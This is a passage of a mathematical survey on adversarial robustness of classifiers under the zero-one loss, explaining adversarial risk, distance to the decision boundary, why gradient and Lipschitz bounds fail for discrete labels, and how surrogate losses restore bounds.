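# Adversarial robustness under the zero-one loss, and what replaces smoothness when a classifier's outputs are discrete

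## Classifiers, the zero-one loss and adversarial risk

A classifier assigns each input one label from a finite list, such as "whale" or "turtle" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Research on adversarial robustness asks how often a classifier errs when someone may slightly alter the input beforehand. Researchers on spam filters studied this question before deep learning. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial example", meaning a correctly classified input that becomes misclassified after a small, carefully chosen change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, searched for the smallest change that flips the predicted label of each test image. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the changes they found averaged about 0.2% of the image's length, with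 both measured as vectors.

### Scores, labels and the zero-one loss

Most classifiers compute numbers first and a label second. A score function gives one real number $s_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the predicted label is the class with the largest score:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_k s_k(x).$$

When classes tie for the highest score, the classifier needs a fixed rule to choose between them. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) predicts the tied class with the highest index, but any other fixed rule would do. The score margin at $x$ is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. It is zero at a tie and positive everywhere else.

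The zero-one loss is 1 if the predicted label differs from the true label $y$ and 0 otherwise. Its average over the data distribution is the ordinary risk, which is the probability that the classifier predicts the wrong label. The scores affect the loss only through which one is largest, so a correct prediction has zero loss whether its margin is 0.001 or 10.

### Adversarial risk

The attack radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The usual norms are $\ell_2$ (Euclidean length), $\ell_\infty$ (the largest change to any one coordinate) and $\ell_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes). Adversarial risk is the probability that some change within the radius gives a wrong label:

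$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon,\ f(x') \ne y\,\big].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary risk $R_0(f)$. A point counts as an error exactly when a harmful $x'$ exists, even if finding one is computationally infeasible.

The true label $y$ in the formula belongs to the original input and stays fixed throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. That is a choice, and as Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, remark, the field has no universally agreed definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the candidates by what they compare $f(x')$ with:

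- the original prediction $f(x)$ ("prediction change");
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
- the true label of the altered input ("error region").

The formula above is the corrupted-instance version, which Gourdeau and colleagues call "constant in the ball". According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), it is the most widely used of the definitions. It is practical because evaluating it requires only the classifier and the labels already in the data set. As *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, the error-region version usually cannot be measured because the altered inputs have no labels.

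The drawback is that the fixed label may be wrong at $x'$. In an extreme case given by Gourdeau and colleagues, inputs are strings of bits, and the true label depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the set changes the true label, so even the true labelling function has adversarial risk 1 if the attacker can flip one bit.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object on the same ground and show altered images from standard data sets whose true label arguably did change. They count $x'$ as an attack only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives it the same label as $x$ and the model agrees with the reference at $x$. They prove that if the reference has the best possible accuracy on the distribution, minimising ordinary risk plus any multiple of their adversarial risk yields a classifier with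 that same accuracy, so the two goals do not conflict. When $x'$ must instead keep the original label of $x$, they also need to assume that the most accurate classifier almost never changes its label within $\varepsilon$ of a data point. The choice of definition therefore matters mainly where the classes are close enough for a perturbation to cross from one to another.

The definitions can also give very different numbers. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output 1 when every bit in a chosen set is 1, on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the learned rule uses 100 bits and the true rule uses 10. By their formulas, an attacker needs about 50 bit flips on average to change the prediction, but at most 11 on average to reach a string where the learned rule is wrong.

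Another family of definitions replaces the worst case with the probability of an error under a random change within the ball. This is called probabilistic robustness, and it is the subject of the benchmark *PRBench* (2025). A classifier can do well on this measure and still be defenceless against an attacker, since the misclassified part of the ball may be tiny but easy for the attacker to find. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), earlier work that trained networks on random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

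### Adversarial risk as a distribution of distances

Define the distance to error of a labelled input as the distance to the nearest wrongly labelled input:

$$d_{\mathrm{err}}(x,y) = \inf\{\|x'-x\| : f(x') \ne y\}.$$

It is zero if the classifier already gets $x$ wrong. If the distance is below $\varepsilon$, an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can succeed, and if it is above $\varepsilon$, none can. When the two are exactly equal, the outcome depends on whether the nearest point is attained, meaning whether the point at the edge of the wrongly labelled region itself carries the wrong label. Hence

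$$\Pr[d_{\mathrm{err}} < \varepsilon] \;\le\; R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \Pr[d_{\mathrm{err}} \le \varepsilon].$$

Pydi and Jog treat the same subtlety as a difference between two ways of enlarging a set. For the interval $(0,1]$, the points that can reach it by a step of at most $\varepsilon$ form $(-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$, while the points whose distance to it is at most $\varepsilon$ form $[-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$, which also includes $-\varepsilon$. The difference can matter in proofs because the first kind of enlargement may not be Borel measurable. It rarely changes the value of the risk, because if the inputs have a probability density, the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon > 0$ from a region have probability zero.

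Adversarial risk is the cumulative distribution function of the distance to error, evaluated at $\varepsilon$. It equals the ordinary risk at $\varepsilon = 0$ and never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows. The increase from 0 to $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but makes an error somewhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of it.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting this whole function instead of quoting one value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots its complement, the share of inputs whose smallest misclassifying change exceeds $\varepsilon$. The whole curve is useful because two classifiers' curves can cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) shows this with two boundaries that both separate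 a toy data set perfectly. At radius $\varepsilon$, the smooth boundary has adversarial risk 0.5 and the squiggly one has 0. At $2\varepsilon$, the smooth boundary's risk is still 0.5, but the squiggly one's is 1.

The ranking of real networks can also change with the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Risse and colleagues compared a network trained on attacked inputs with one trained on a "robust loss". Under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255, the first network had the lower error rate, 38% against 43%, but at 4/255 it had the higher, 68% against 57%. Scionis and colleagues find that moving the $\ell_2$ radius away from a leading benchmark's reference value shifts 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in current rankings.

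A successful attack finds a misclassified point, but not necessarily the closest one. The distance it finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, so all such measured curves give a lower bound on the true risk at each radius.

### Distance to the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, and an input's distance to the boundary is its distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label. This distance doesn't depend on the true label. For a correctly classified input, it equals the distance to error. For a misclassified input, the distance to error is zero, but the distance to the boundary may be large, in which case small perturbations don't change the wrong prediction.

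Adversarial risk therefore splits into two parts, an identity that Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, take from earlier work:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = R_0(f) + \Pr\big[\,f(x) = y \text{ and some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \ne f(x)\,\big].$$

The second term is the amount by which adversarial risk exceeds ordinary risk. Without the condition $f(x)=y$, this term becomes the boundary mass, which is at least as large.

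### Three classes in the plane

A small example makes these distances concrete. Let the input be a point $(x_1, x_2)$ and let the three scores be

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_2 = -x_1, \qquad s_3 = x_2.$$

At the input $(0.6, 0.2)$ the scores are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2. Class 1 has the highest score, with a score margin of 0.4. It ties with class 2 along the line $x_1 = 0$ and with class 3 along the line $x_1 = x_2$.

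The distance to each line follows from the gradient, the vector of a function's rates of change along each coordinate. The gap $s_1 - s_2 = 2x_1$ has gradient $(2, 0)$, and the gap $s_1 - s_3 = x_1 - x_2$ has gradient $(1, -1)$. For linear scores, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each gap by the length of its gradient and take the smallest result. The results are $1.2/2 = 0.6$ for class 2 and $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.283$ for class 3, so the distance to the boundary is about 0.283. The closest point on the boundary is $(0.4, 0.4)$.

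If the true label is 1, the distance to error is also 0.283, so an attack of radius 0.25 fails and one of radius 0.3 succeeds. At a radius of exactly $0.4/\sqrt{2}$, the outcome depends on the tie rule. Zhong's rule assigns the tie to class 3, so the attack succeeds, but it would fail under a rule favouring the lowest index. If the true label is 3, the input is already misclassified and its distance to error is 0, although its distance to the boundary is still 0.283.

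The figure of 0.6 for class 2 is the distance to the line where scores 1 and 2 tie. At the nearest point of that line, $(0, 0.2)$, class 3 beats both of them, so the region that the classifier labels 2 begins only at the origin, $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.632$ away. The smallest of the quotients is still the right distance to the boundary, because no other class overtakes class 1 before the nearest tie line.

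A different norm changes the divisor. The dual norm of a gradient is the most that a linear function can change per unit step, with the step measured in the attacker's norm. For $\ell_2$ it is again the Euclidean length. For $\ell_\infty$ it is the sum of the absolute entries, since the attacker may move every coordinate at once and the effects add up. For $\ell_1$ it is the largest absolute entry, since the attacker does best to spend everything on one coordinate. Göpfert and colleagues derive the corresponding distances to a line or plane, which for this input are:

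| Rival | Score | Gap to class 1 | $\ell_2$ distance to tie | $\ell_\infty$ distance to tie | $\ell_1$ distance to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Class 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

### From smooth scores to discrete labels

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For a linear function it equals the dual norm of the gradient, so the gap $x_1 - x_2$ has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{2}$ under $\ell_2$. The gap of 0.4 in the example therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance, so closing it takes a perturbation of at least $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.283$. The same argument applies to nonlinear scores, but the safe radius it gives may be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary.

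Unlike the classifier's scores, the zero-one loss has an infinite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the line $x_1 = x_2$. Its gradient is also uninformative, because the loss is flat around points such as $(0.6, 0.2)$. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) therefore treats the Lipschitz constant as ill-defined for classifiers with discrete outputs.

The same flatness is a problem for training. Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the derivative of the zero-one loss is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot reduce the loss. Practitioners instead minimise a surrogate loss that is easier to optimise. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ and a single score $s(x)$, one example is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y s(x)})$, which falls smoothly as the score moves towards the correct side. Under attack, a surrogate gives an expected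 worst-case loss rather than a probability of error.

The rise in risk, $R_\varepsilon(f) - R_0(f)$, is well defined for every classifier, even one whose labels change abruptly. Computing it directly would require searching a whole ball around every input, so a bound is useful. If smoothness of the loss cannot provide that bound, it has to come from some other property of a classifier with discrete outputs.

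## Why gradient and Lipschitz bounds fail for the zero-one loss

There are two standard bounds on how much an attacker can raise a loss that changes smoothly with the input. One uses the gradient at the attacked input, and the other uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere. For the zero-one loss, the gradient bound is zero even where an attack would succeed, and the Lipschitz bound is infinite.

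### Bounds for a differentiable loss

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, holding the true label constant. The attacker adds a perturbation $v$ with $\|v\| \le \varepsilon$. If $\ell$ has two continuous derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\ell(x+v) = \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)\cdot v + \tfrac12\, v^\top H(z)\, v,$$

where $H(z)$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point $z$ between $x$ and $x+v$. By the definition of the dual norm, the middle term is at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$. Let $C \ge 0$ be a number that $u^\top H(z)u$ never exceeds when $\|u\|=1$. Then

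$$\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+v) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \tfrac12 C\varepsilon^2 .$$

Averaging both sides over the data bounds the expected worst-case loss.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, drop the curvature term and keep only the gradient. This was a good approximation in their experiments, where networks with larger average gradient norms were more vulnerable, in a one-to-one relationship. They also explain why the dual norm can be so large. The effects of random noise on each coordinate largely cancel, whereas those of an attack add up. In a freshly initialised network with $d$ inputs, a typical weight has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the output by about $d\cdot\varepsilon/\sqrt d = \varepsilon\sqrt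 d$. By this reasoning, going from a 32×32 colour image to a 224×224 one makes the same per-pixel attack seven times as strong. In the experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

Dropping the curvature term is still risky. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a small gradient at a data point gives little protection if the gradient grows quickly nearby. In this situation, which researchers call gradient masking, the model resists attacks that follow the gradient, but slightly larger perturbations can fool it.

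*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) replaces the curvature term with $\omega(\varepsilon)$, the largest error of the linear approximation over all inputs and all perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$. This quantity is defined even for losses without second derivatives.

The Lipschitz bound needs no derivatives. If $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $\ell(x+v) \le \ell(x) + \varepsilon L$ for every allowed $v$, so the expected worst-case loss is at most the expected loss plus $\varepsilon L$. For the zero-one loss, the same argument would give $R_\varepsilon(f) \le R_0(f) + \varepsilon L$, but no finite $L$ exists.

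Finlay and Oberman also rearrange the inequality to get a safe radius, like the earlier one based on the gap between scores. If the classifier is right whenever the loss is below a threshold $\ell_0$, an attacker needs a perturbation of size at least $(\ell_0-\ell(x))/L$ to cause an error. This guarantee is often loose because $L$ is the loss's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from $x$.

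### Shifts of the whole data distribution

A similar formula holds when the attacker shifts the data distribution as a whole. The usual measure of such a shift is the Wasserstein distance. Consider every way of moving the probability mass of one distribution so that it forms the other. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the smallest achievable value of $(\text{average of distance}^p)^{1/p}$. Let $V(\delta)$ be the largest expected loss over all distributions within distance $\delta$ of the data distribution. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove that for $1<p<\infty$

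$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*^q\big)^{1/q} + o(\delta), \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $o(\delta)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than $\delta$.

For $p=2$ the coefficient is the root mean square of the gradient norm. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the gradient norm is 0 at one and 2 at the other. The mean is 1, but the root mean square is about 1.41. The root mean square is larger because the attacker's budget covers the whole distribution, so the attacker can use all of it on the input where the loss is steep.

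The theorem assumes that the data have a finite $p$-th moment and that the loss has a continuous gradient in the input, which grows no faster than a constant times $1+|x|^{p-1}$. With a further condition on the best-fitting models, the result also covers refitting the model to prepare for the worst shift. This refitting makes no first-order difference when $\delta$ is small.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, apply the formula to image classifiers, assuming a Lipschitz loss. They include the case $p=\infty$, in which every input may move by up to $\delta$, as in an ordinary attack. Then $q=1$, and the coefficient is the mean gradient norm, the same as from averaging the Taylor bound. Accuracy under attack is the expectation of a function that jumps between 0 and 1, so it does not satisfy the Lipschitz assumption, and they have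 to link it to the smoother loss to draw conclusions about it.

More precise approximations of the worst-case risk need a smoother loss. For a Lipschitz loss, the worst-case risk differs from the ordinary expected loss by an amount of order $\delta$. *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that the gradient changes by at most a constant times $\text{distance}^k$, with $0<k\le1$. The expected loss plus the gradient term then approximates the worst-case risk with an error of order $\delta^{1+k}$, for bounded inputs and $p>1+k$. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) gives a second-order expansion, which for an expected loss requires two continuous derivatives, a concavity condition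 and a gradient whose size stays above some positive constant at almost every data point. The zero-one loss fails the last requirement because its gradient is zero at almost every input.

Bartl and colleagues also encounter a discontinuity when they consider engineering problems, where the goal is to limit the probability that a system's output lands in a set of bad outcomes. They propose using the average distance to that set instead of the probability. If the set is convex, the distance to it has a gradient of length 1 at every point outside the set, so their theorem applies.

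### The zero-one loss in the same formulas

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ with true label "positive", and the classifier predicts "positive" when $x>0$. The zero-one loss is 0 for $x>0$ and 1 for $x<0$, so its first-order term at $x=0.1$ is 0, even though an attack of radius 0.2 can move the input below zero and cause a misclassification.

The coefficient of Bartl and colleagues is also 0 here if the inputs have a density. Yet the true rise can grow faster than in proportion to $\delta$, because the attacker only needs to move the inputs nearest the boundary. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a loss with a jump violates its assumptions, but it would be a mistake to compute the gradient almost everywhere and use the formula anyway.

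The Lipschitz bound, by contrast, is too large to be useful, because the jump makes $L$ infinite. For the inputs 0.0001 and −0.0001, the ratio of the change in loss to the distance between them is 5,000, and closer pairs give larger ratios.

Keeping the remainder of the Taylor bound doesn't help either. For this loss, $\omega(\varepsilon)$ equals 1 at every positive radius, because some correctly classified input always lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The bound on the loss under attack at a correctly classified input is therefore $0+0+1$. Computing the remainder separately at each input, instead of taking the worst case, would require already knowing what the bound was meant to determine. At a correctly classified input, the remainder is 1 if an attack can succeed and 0 if none can.

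A sigmoid shows how the two failures develop. The function $\sigma(kx) = 1/(1+e^{-kx})$ rises from 0 to 1 and becomes steeper as $k$ grows, so the loss $1-\sigma(kx)$ approaches the zero-one loss. The magnitude of the loss's slope is $k\,\sigma(kx)(1-\sigma(kx))$, and its maximum, $k/4$ at $x=0$, is the Lipschitz constant. At $k=100$ and $x=0.1$, the slope's magnitude is about 0.0045, while the Lipschitz constant is 25. An attacker with radius 0.2 can move the input to −0.1, which produces an error. The table compares the rise in loss from that move with the estimates from the slope and the Lipschitz constant.

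| $k$ | Slope at $x=0.1$ | Lipschitz constant | 0.2 × slope | 0.2 × Lipschitz constant | Rise from moving $x$ to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 25 | 0.0009 | 5 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | about $4\times10^{-41}$ | 250 | about $7\times10^{-42}$ | 50 | 1.0000 |
| limit | 0 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 1 |

At $k=1$ both estimates are very accurate. At $k=100$ the gradient estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100, and the Lipschitz bound on the rise in loss is 5, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Adding the curvature term makes the gradient estimate a valid bound, but the largest second derivative is about $0.096k^2$, so this term alone is about 19 at $k=100$.

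As $k$ grows, the slope concentrates in a narrow strip around $x=0$ rather than vanishing altogether. Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, all with true label "positive". The average slope is then $\tfrac12\tanh(k/2)$, which tends to ½. Multiplying this limit by a small $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon/2$, the probability that $x$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$, which is the correct rise in adversarial risk. The step itself has an average slope of 0, because taking the limit before the derivative loses the jump. Total variation, a weaker form of smoothness, would still count the jump.

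### Sampling gradients near a jump

Sampling can miss the jump even when $k$ is finite. At $k=1{,}000$, 99% of the sigmoid's rise occurs within about 0.005 of zero, and a sample of 100 uniform inputs will more likely than not contain no point in that range.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) demonstrates this weakness in CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a perturbation must be to change a network's prediction. CLEVER samples gradients around an input and infers a local Lipschitz constant from them. Goodfellow's counterexample adds an initial step to a vulnerable network, rounding each input value to a multiple of 1/255. This only reduces the input to 8 bits of precision, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

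CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function isn't Lipschitz. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing the jumps with steep ramps, which makes the function Lipschitz. Narrowing the ramps then makes the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small. Rounding on a digital computer also turns every non-constant function into a staircase, so the problem can arise unintentionally.

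*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses the network's scores rather than the output of a saturating sigmoid, and that it samples gradients at many perturbed images. The paper still treats non-differentiable layers, such as one that rounds the input, as a problem. This reply partly answers the objection about saturation, which occurs in the lower rows of the table. But choosing a label from the scores is also a step function, and the method avoids it only by measuring something other than the label.

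### Why the position of the data matters

A loss can lack a Lipschitz constant and still have a useful bound. *Concave Certificates* (2026) considers the loss $|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle|^\alpha$ of a linear predictor with weights $\theta$. For $\alpha=\tfrac12$ its slope is infinite where the prediction is exactly right. However, a perturbation of size $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\|\theta\|_*$, so if the current error is $r$, the loss rises by at most

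$$\big(|r|+t\|\theta\|_*\big)^\alpha - |r|^\alpha .$$

With $r=0$, $\|\theta\|_*=1$ and $t=0.01$, the bound is 0.1, and it shrinks to zero as $t$ does. The zero-one loss has no such bound, because it can jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

A useful bound on the rise in adversarial risk must therefore depend on where the data lie. If the data consist of two inputs, 0.01 and −0.01, the classifier that predicts the sign of $x$ gets both right, but its adversarial risk at radius 0.02 is 1. If the inputs are 1 and −1 instead, its adversarial risk at that radius is 0. The ordinary risk is 0 in both cases, so a bound $R_0+\varepsilon L$ that covers both needs $L\ge50$. Inputs closer to zero can be misclassified at a smaller radius, which requires a larger $L$.

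Zhang and colleagues find a related difference between classification and regression (predicting a continuous quantity). Their classifier estimates the probability of each label by fitting polynomials within small cells. If that probability has smoothness $\beta$ in every direction, the cells need a width of order $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$ under attack, compared with order $\varepsilon$ in regression. For $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the width is 0.1 rather than 0.01, up to constants. The wider cells smooth the estimate more, which limits how many inputs lie within reach of a label change.

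### Rescaling the scores

A classifier's scores are often Lipschitz even though its labels are not. However, multiplying all scores by 10 raises their Lipschitz constant tenfold without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* uses this argument to reject the constant as a measure of the classifier's robustness, since it need not reflect the shape of the decision boundary.

In the three-class example, this raises the gap between scores 1 and 3 at $(0.6, 0.2)$ from 0.4 to 4 and the gap's Lipschitz constant from $\sqrt2$ to about 14.1. The distance to the boundary is still 0.283.

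No bound of the form $R_\varepsilon(f) \le R_0(f) + c\,\varepsilon\,L(s)$ can hold for every classifier, where $L(s)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's scores and $c$ is a universal constant. Multiplying the scores by a small enough positive number makes the last term as small as desired without changing either risk. The bound would then imply $R_\varepsilon(f)=R_0(f)$ for every classifier with Lipschitz scores, which is false.

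The sigmoid table illustrates the same problem. Every finite $k$ gives the same classifier, because $\sigma(kx)$ exceeds ½ exactly when $x>0$. The distance from $x=0.1$ to the boundary is therefore 0.1 in every row, yet the Lipschitz constant ranges from 0.25 to 250. The slope at $x=0.1$ increases until $k$ is about 15 and then falls toward zero.

Finlay and Oberman describe a practical example. Many networks divide their scores by a number called the temperature, then turn them into probabilities with the softmax function. A very high temperature makes all gradients small, but it also pushes all $N$ class probabilities towards $1/N$, so the gap that the attacker must close shrinks to zero. A temperature near zero pushes the output towards full certainty in one class and sends the Lipschitz constant to infinity. In both limits their guaranteed radius, which is the gap divided by the constant,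 goes to zero, even though the predicted labels stay the same. Multiplying the scores without applying softmax would scale the gap and the constant equally, leaving the radius unchanged.

### Nearby parameters, opposite labels

The jump also causes trouble when the parameters change and the input stays put. Results on how well a trained model will do on new data usually have to hold for every possible setting of its parameters at once. With finitely many classifiers, one can add up the probabilities that the claim fails for each. With infinitely many, a standard technique is the covering argument:

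1. Choose a finite grid of parameter settings, so that every setting is close to a grid point.
2. Prove the claim for all the grid points together.
3. Extend it to the settings in between, on the ground that nearby parameters give nearby functions.

The law of robustness, a theorem linking smoothness to the number of parameters, relies on this technique. For classifiers, the third step can fail.

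*The Price of Robustness* gives the example $s_w(x) = w\tanh(x)$ with $-1\le w\le1$, where the sign of the score is the predicted label. Since $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, changing $w$ by a small amount $\tau$ changes the score by less than $\tau$ at every input. But moving $w$ from $\tau/2$ to $-\tau/2$ flips the label at every $x$ except 0. If the true label is the sign of $x$ and no input is exactly 0, the ordinary risk goes from 0 to 1. A finer grid of $w$ values doesn't help, because the same flip happens whether $\tau$ is $0.1$ or $10^{-9}$.

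Apart from $w=0$, this toy family contains only two different classifiers, so one could count them instead of using a grid, but a large network offers no such shortcut. The example also shows that robustness to changes in the input does not imply robustness to changes in the parameters. For both signs of $w$, the only boundary point is $x=0$, so an input at $x=2$ is a distance of 2 from the boundary. The average distance to the boundary can therefore be large even though a tiny change in $w$ reverses nearly every label. To repair the third step, the paper also requires the scores to stay away from zero on average.

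### More than two classes

With two classes, the sign of a single score gives the label, and the decision boundary is where that score is zero. With more classes, each must be compared with several others, so no single signed score describes the whole classifier. Finlay and Oberman use the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the true class, which is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. This function is different for each true label, and it has a kink wherever the highest-scoring other class changes.

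The gradient estimate can fail because of the kink even when all the scores are linear. Take the earlier scores $s_1=x_1$, $s_2=-x_1$ and $s_3=x_2$, and the input $(0.2,-0.1)$ with true label 1. The scores are 0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, so class 3 is the runner-up and the loss is −0.3. Its gradient has length $\sqrt2$. For an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.205, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is $-0.3+0.205\sqrt2\approx-0.010$, which wrongly implies that the input is safe. Moving the input to $(-0.005,-0.1)$ gives class 2 the highest score and raises the loss to +0.010. The input is 0.2 from a tie with class 2 and 0.212 from a tie with class 3, although class 3 has the higher score. The Lipschitz bound remains valid because the loss has Lipschitz constant 2, which guarantees a radius of 0.15.

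Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a change from one wrong label to another leaves the zero-one loss at 1. With more than two classes, this is another reason the boundary mass can exceed the rise in risk.

An attacker can also move inputs from more than two classes to the same point. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) starts from an earlier formula for the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach, including classifiers that split their prediction among several labels. The formula has a constraint for every subset of classes whose inputs an attacker could move to a common point. Ten classes form 45 pairs but 1,023 non-empty subsets.

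Constraints on single classes and pairs alone can underestimate the adversarial risk. Suppose three inputs are equally likely, each from a different class, and an attacker can move all three to the same point. The classifier's label probabilities there sum to 1, so its average accuracy is at most ⅓ and its adversarial risk is at least ⅔. With only the single-class and pair constraints, the formula gives ½. Leaving out the larger subsets saves computation and still gives a valid lower bound, but here the bound is ⅙ too low.

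## Replacing the zero-one loss by a differentiable one

The bounds for smooth losses become useful again when the zero-one loss is replaced by a surrogate that lies above it, which training needs anyway. Any upper bound on such a surrogate under attack is also an upper bound on the zero-one loss under attack. But minimising the surrogate under attack may not minimise adversarial risk. For the convex losses in common use, whether it does depends on the data.

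### Upper bounds from a surrogate

In the two-class case, the true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the predicted label is the sign of a single score $s(x)$. Most surrogates in this section have the form $\varphi(y\,s(x))$, where $\varphi$ is continuous, never increases, and tends to zero as its argument grows. Examples are the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-z)$.

Suppose an attacker can reach a point $x'$ where the score has the wrong sign. Then $y\,s(x') \le 0$, so the surrogate there is at least $\varphi(0)$. Frank uses this step to show that

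$$R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\varphi(0)}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\big(y\,s(x')\big)\Big].$$

For the hinge loss $\varphi(0)=1$, and for the logistic loss $\varphi(0)=\log 2\approx0.693$. Both have slopes of at most 1, so if the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, the Lipschitz argument gives

$$R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\varphi(0)}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(y\,s(x))\big] + \varepsilon L\Big).$$

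This bound resembles $R_0(f)+c\,\varepsilon L$, which fails because shrinking the scores makes its last term vanish. Here the first term also depends on the scale of the scores. As the scores shrink to zero, the surrogate loss rises to $\varphi(0)$ and the bound rises to 1, which holds trivially.

For example, let the inputs be 1 and −1, with the sign of the input as the true label. Take the score $kx$, the hinge loss and an attack radius of 0.2. The adversarial risk is 0 for every positive $k$, but the bounds vary:

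| $k$ | Hinge loss without attack | Lipschitz bound | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At $k=1.25$ the worst-case hinge loss reaches zero, which proves that no attack succeeds. The Lipschitz bound never gets below 0.2, because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, even where the hinge loss is flat.

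In practice, adversarial training searches for a perturbation that raises the surrogate loss, then adjusts the network to lower it at the perturbed input. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so only a proven upper bound on the worst-case surrogate loss gives a valid upper bound on adversarial risk.

Surrogates work best when the two classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Some classifier then has zero adversarial risk, and the smallest possible worst-case surrogate loss is also zero. Driving the surrogate loss to zero therefore drives adversarial risk to zero, even if the surrogate is convex. For example, an average worst-case logistic loss of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial risk of at most $0.01/\ln 2\approx0.0144$.

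### A law of robustness for cross-entropy

Surrogates also allow theorems about smoothness that have no direct counterpart for labels. In *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024) prove that a model with too few parameters can fit noisy labels closely only if its outputs change steeply with its inputs. Their result extends a law that Bubeck and Sellke proved mainly for squared error.

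A Bregman divergence measures how far a strictly convex function $\psi$ at the true value $y$ lies above its tangent at the prediction $\hat y$:

$$D_\psi(y,\hat y) = \psi(y)-\psi(\hat y)-\nabla\psi(\hat y)\cdot(y-\hat y).$$

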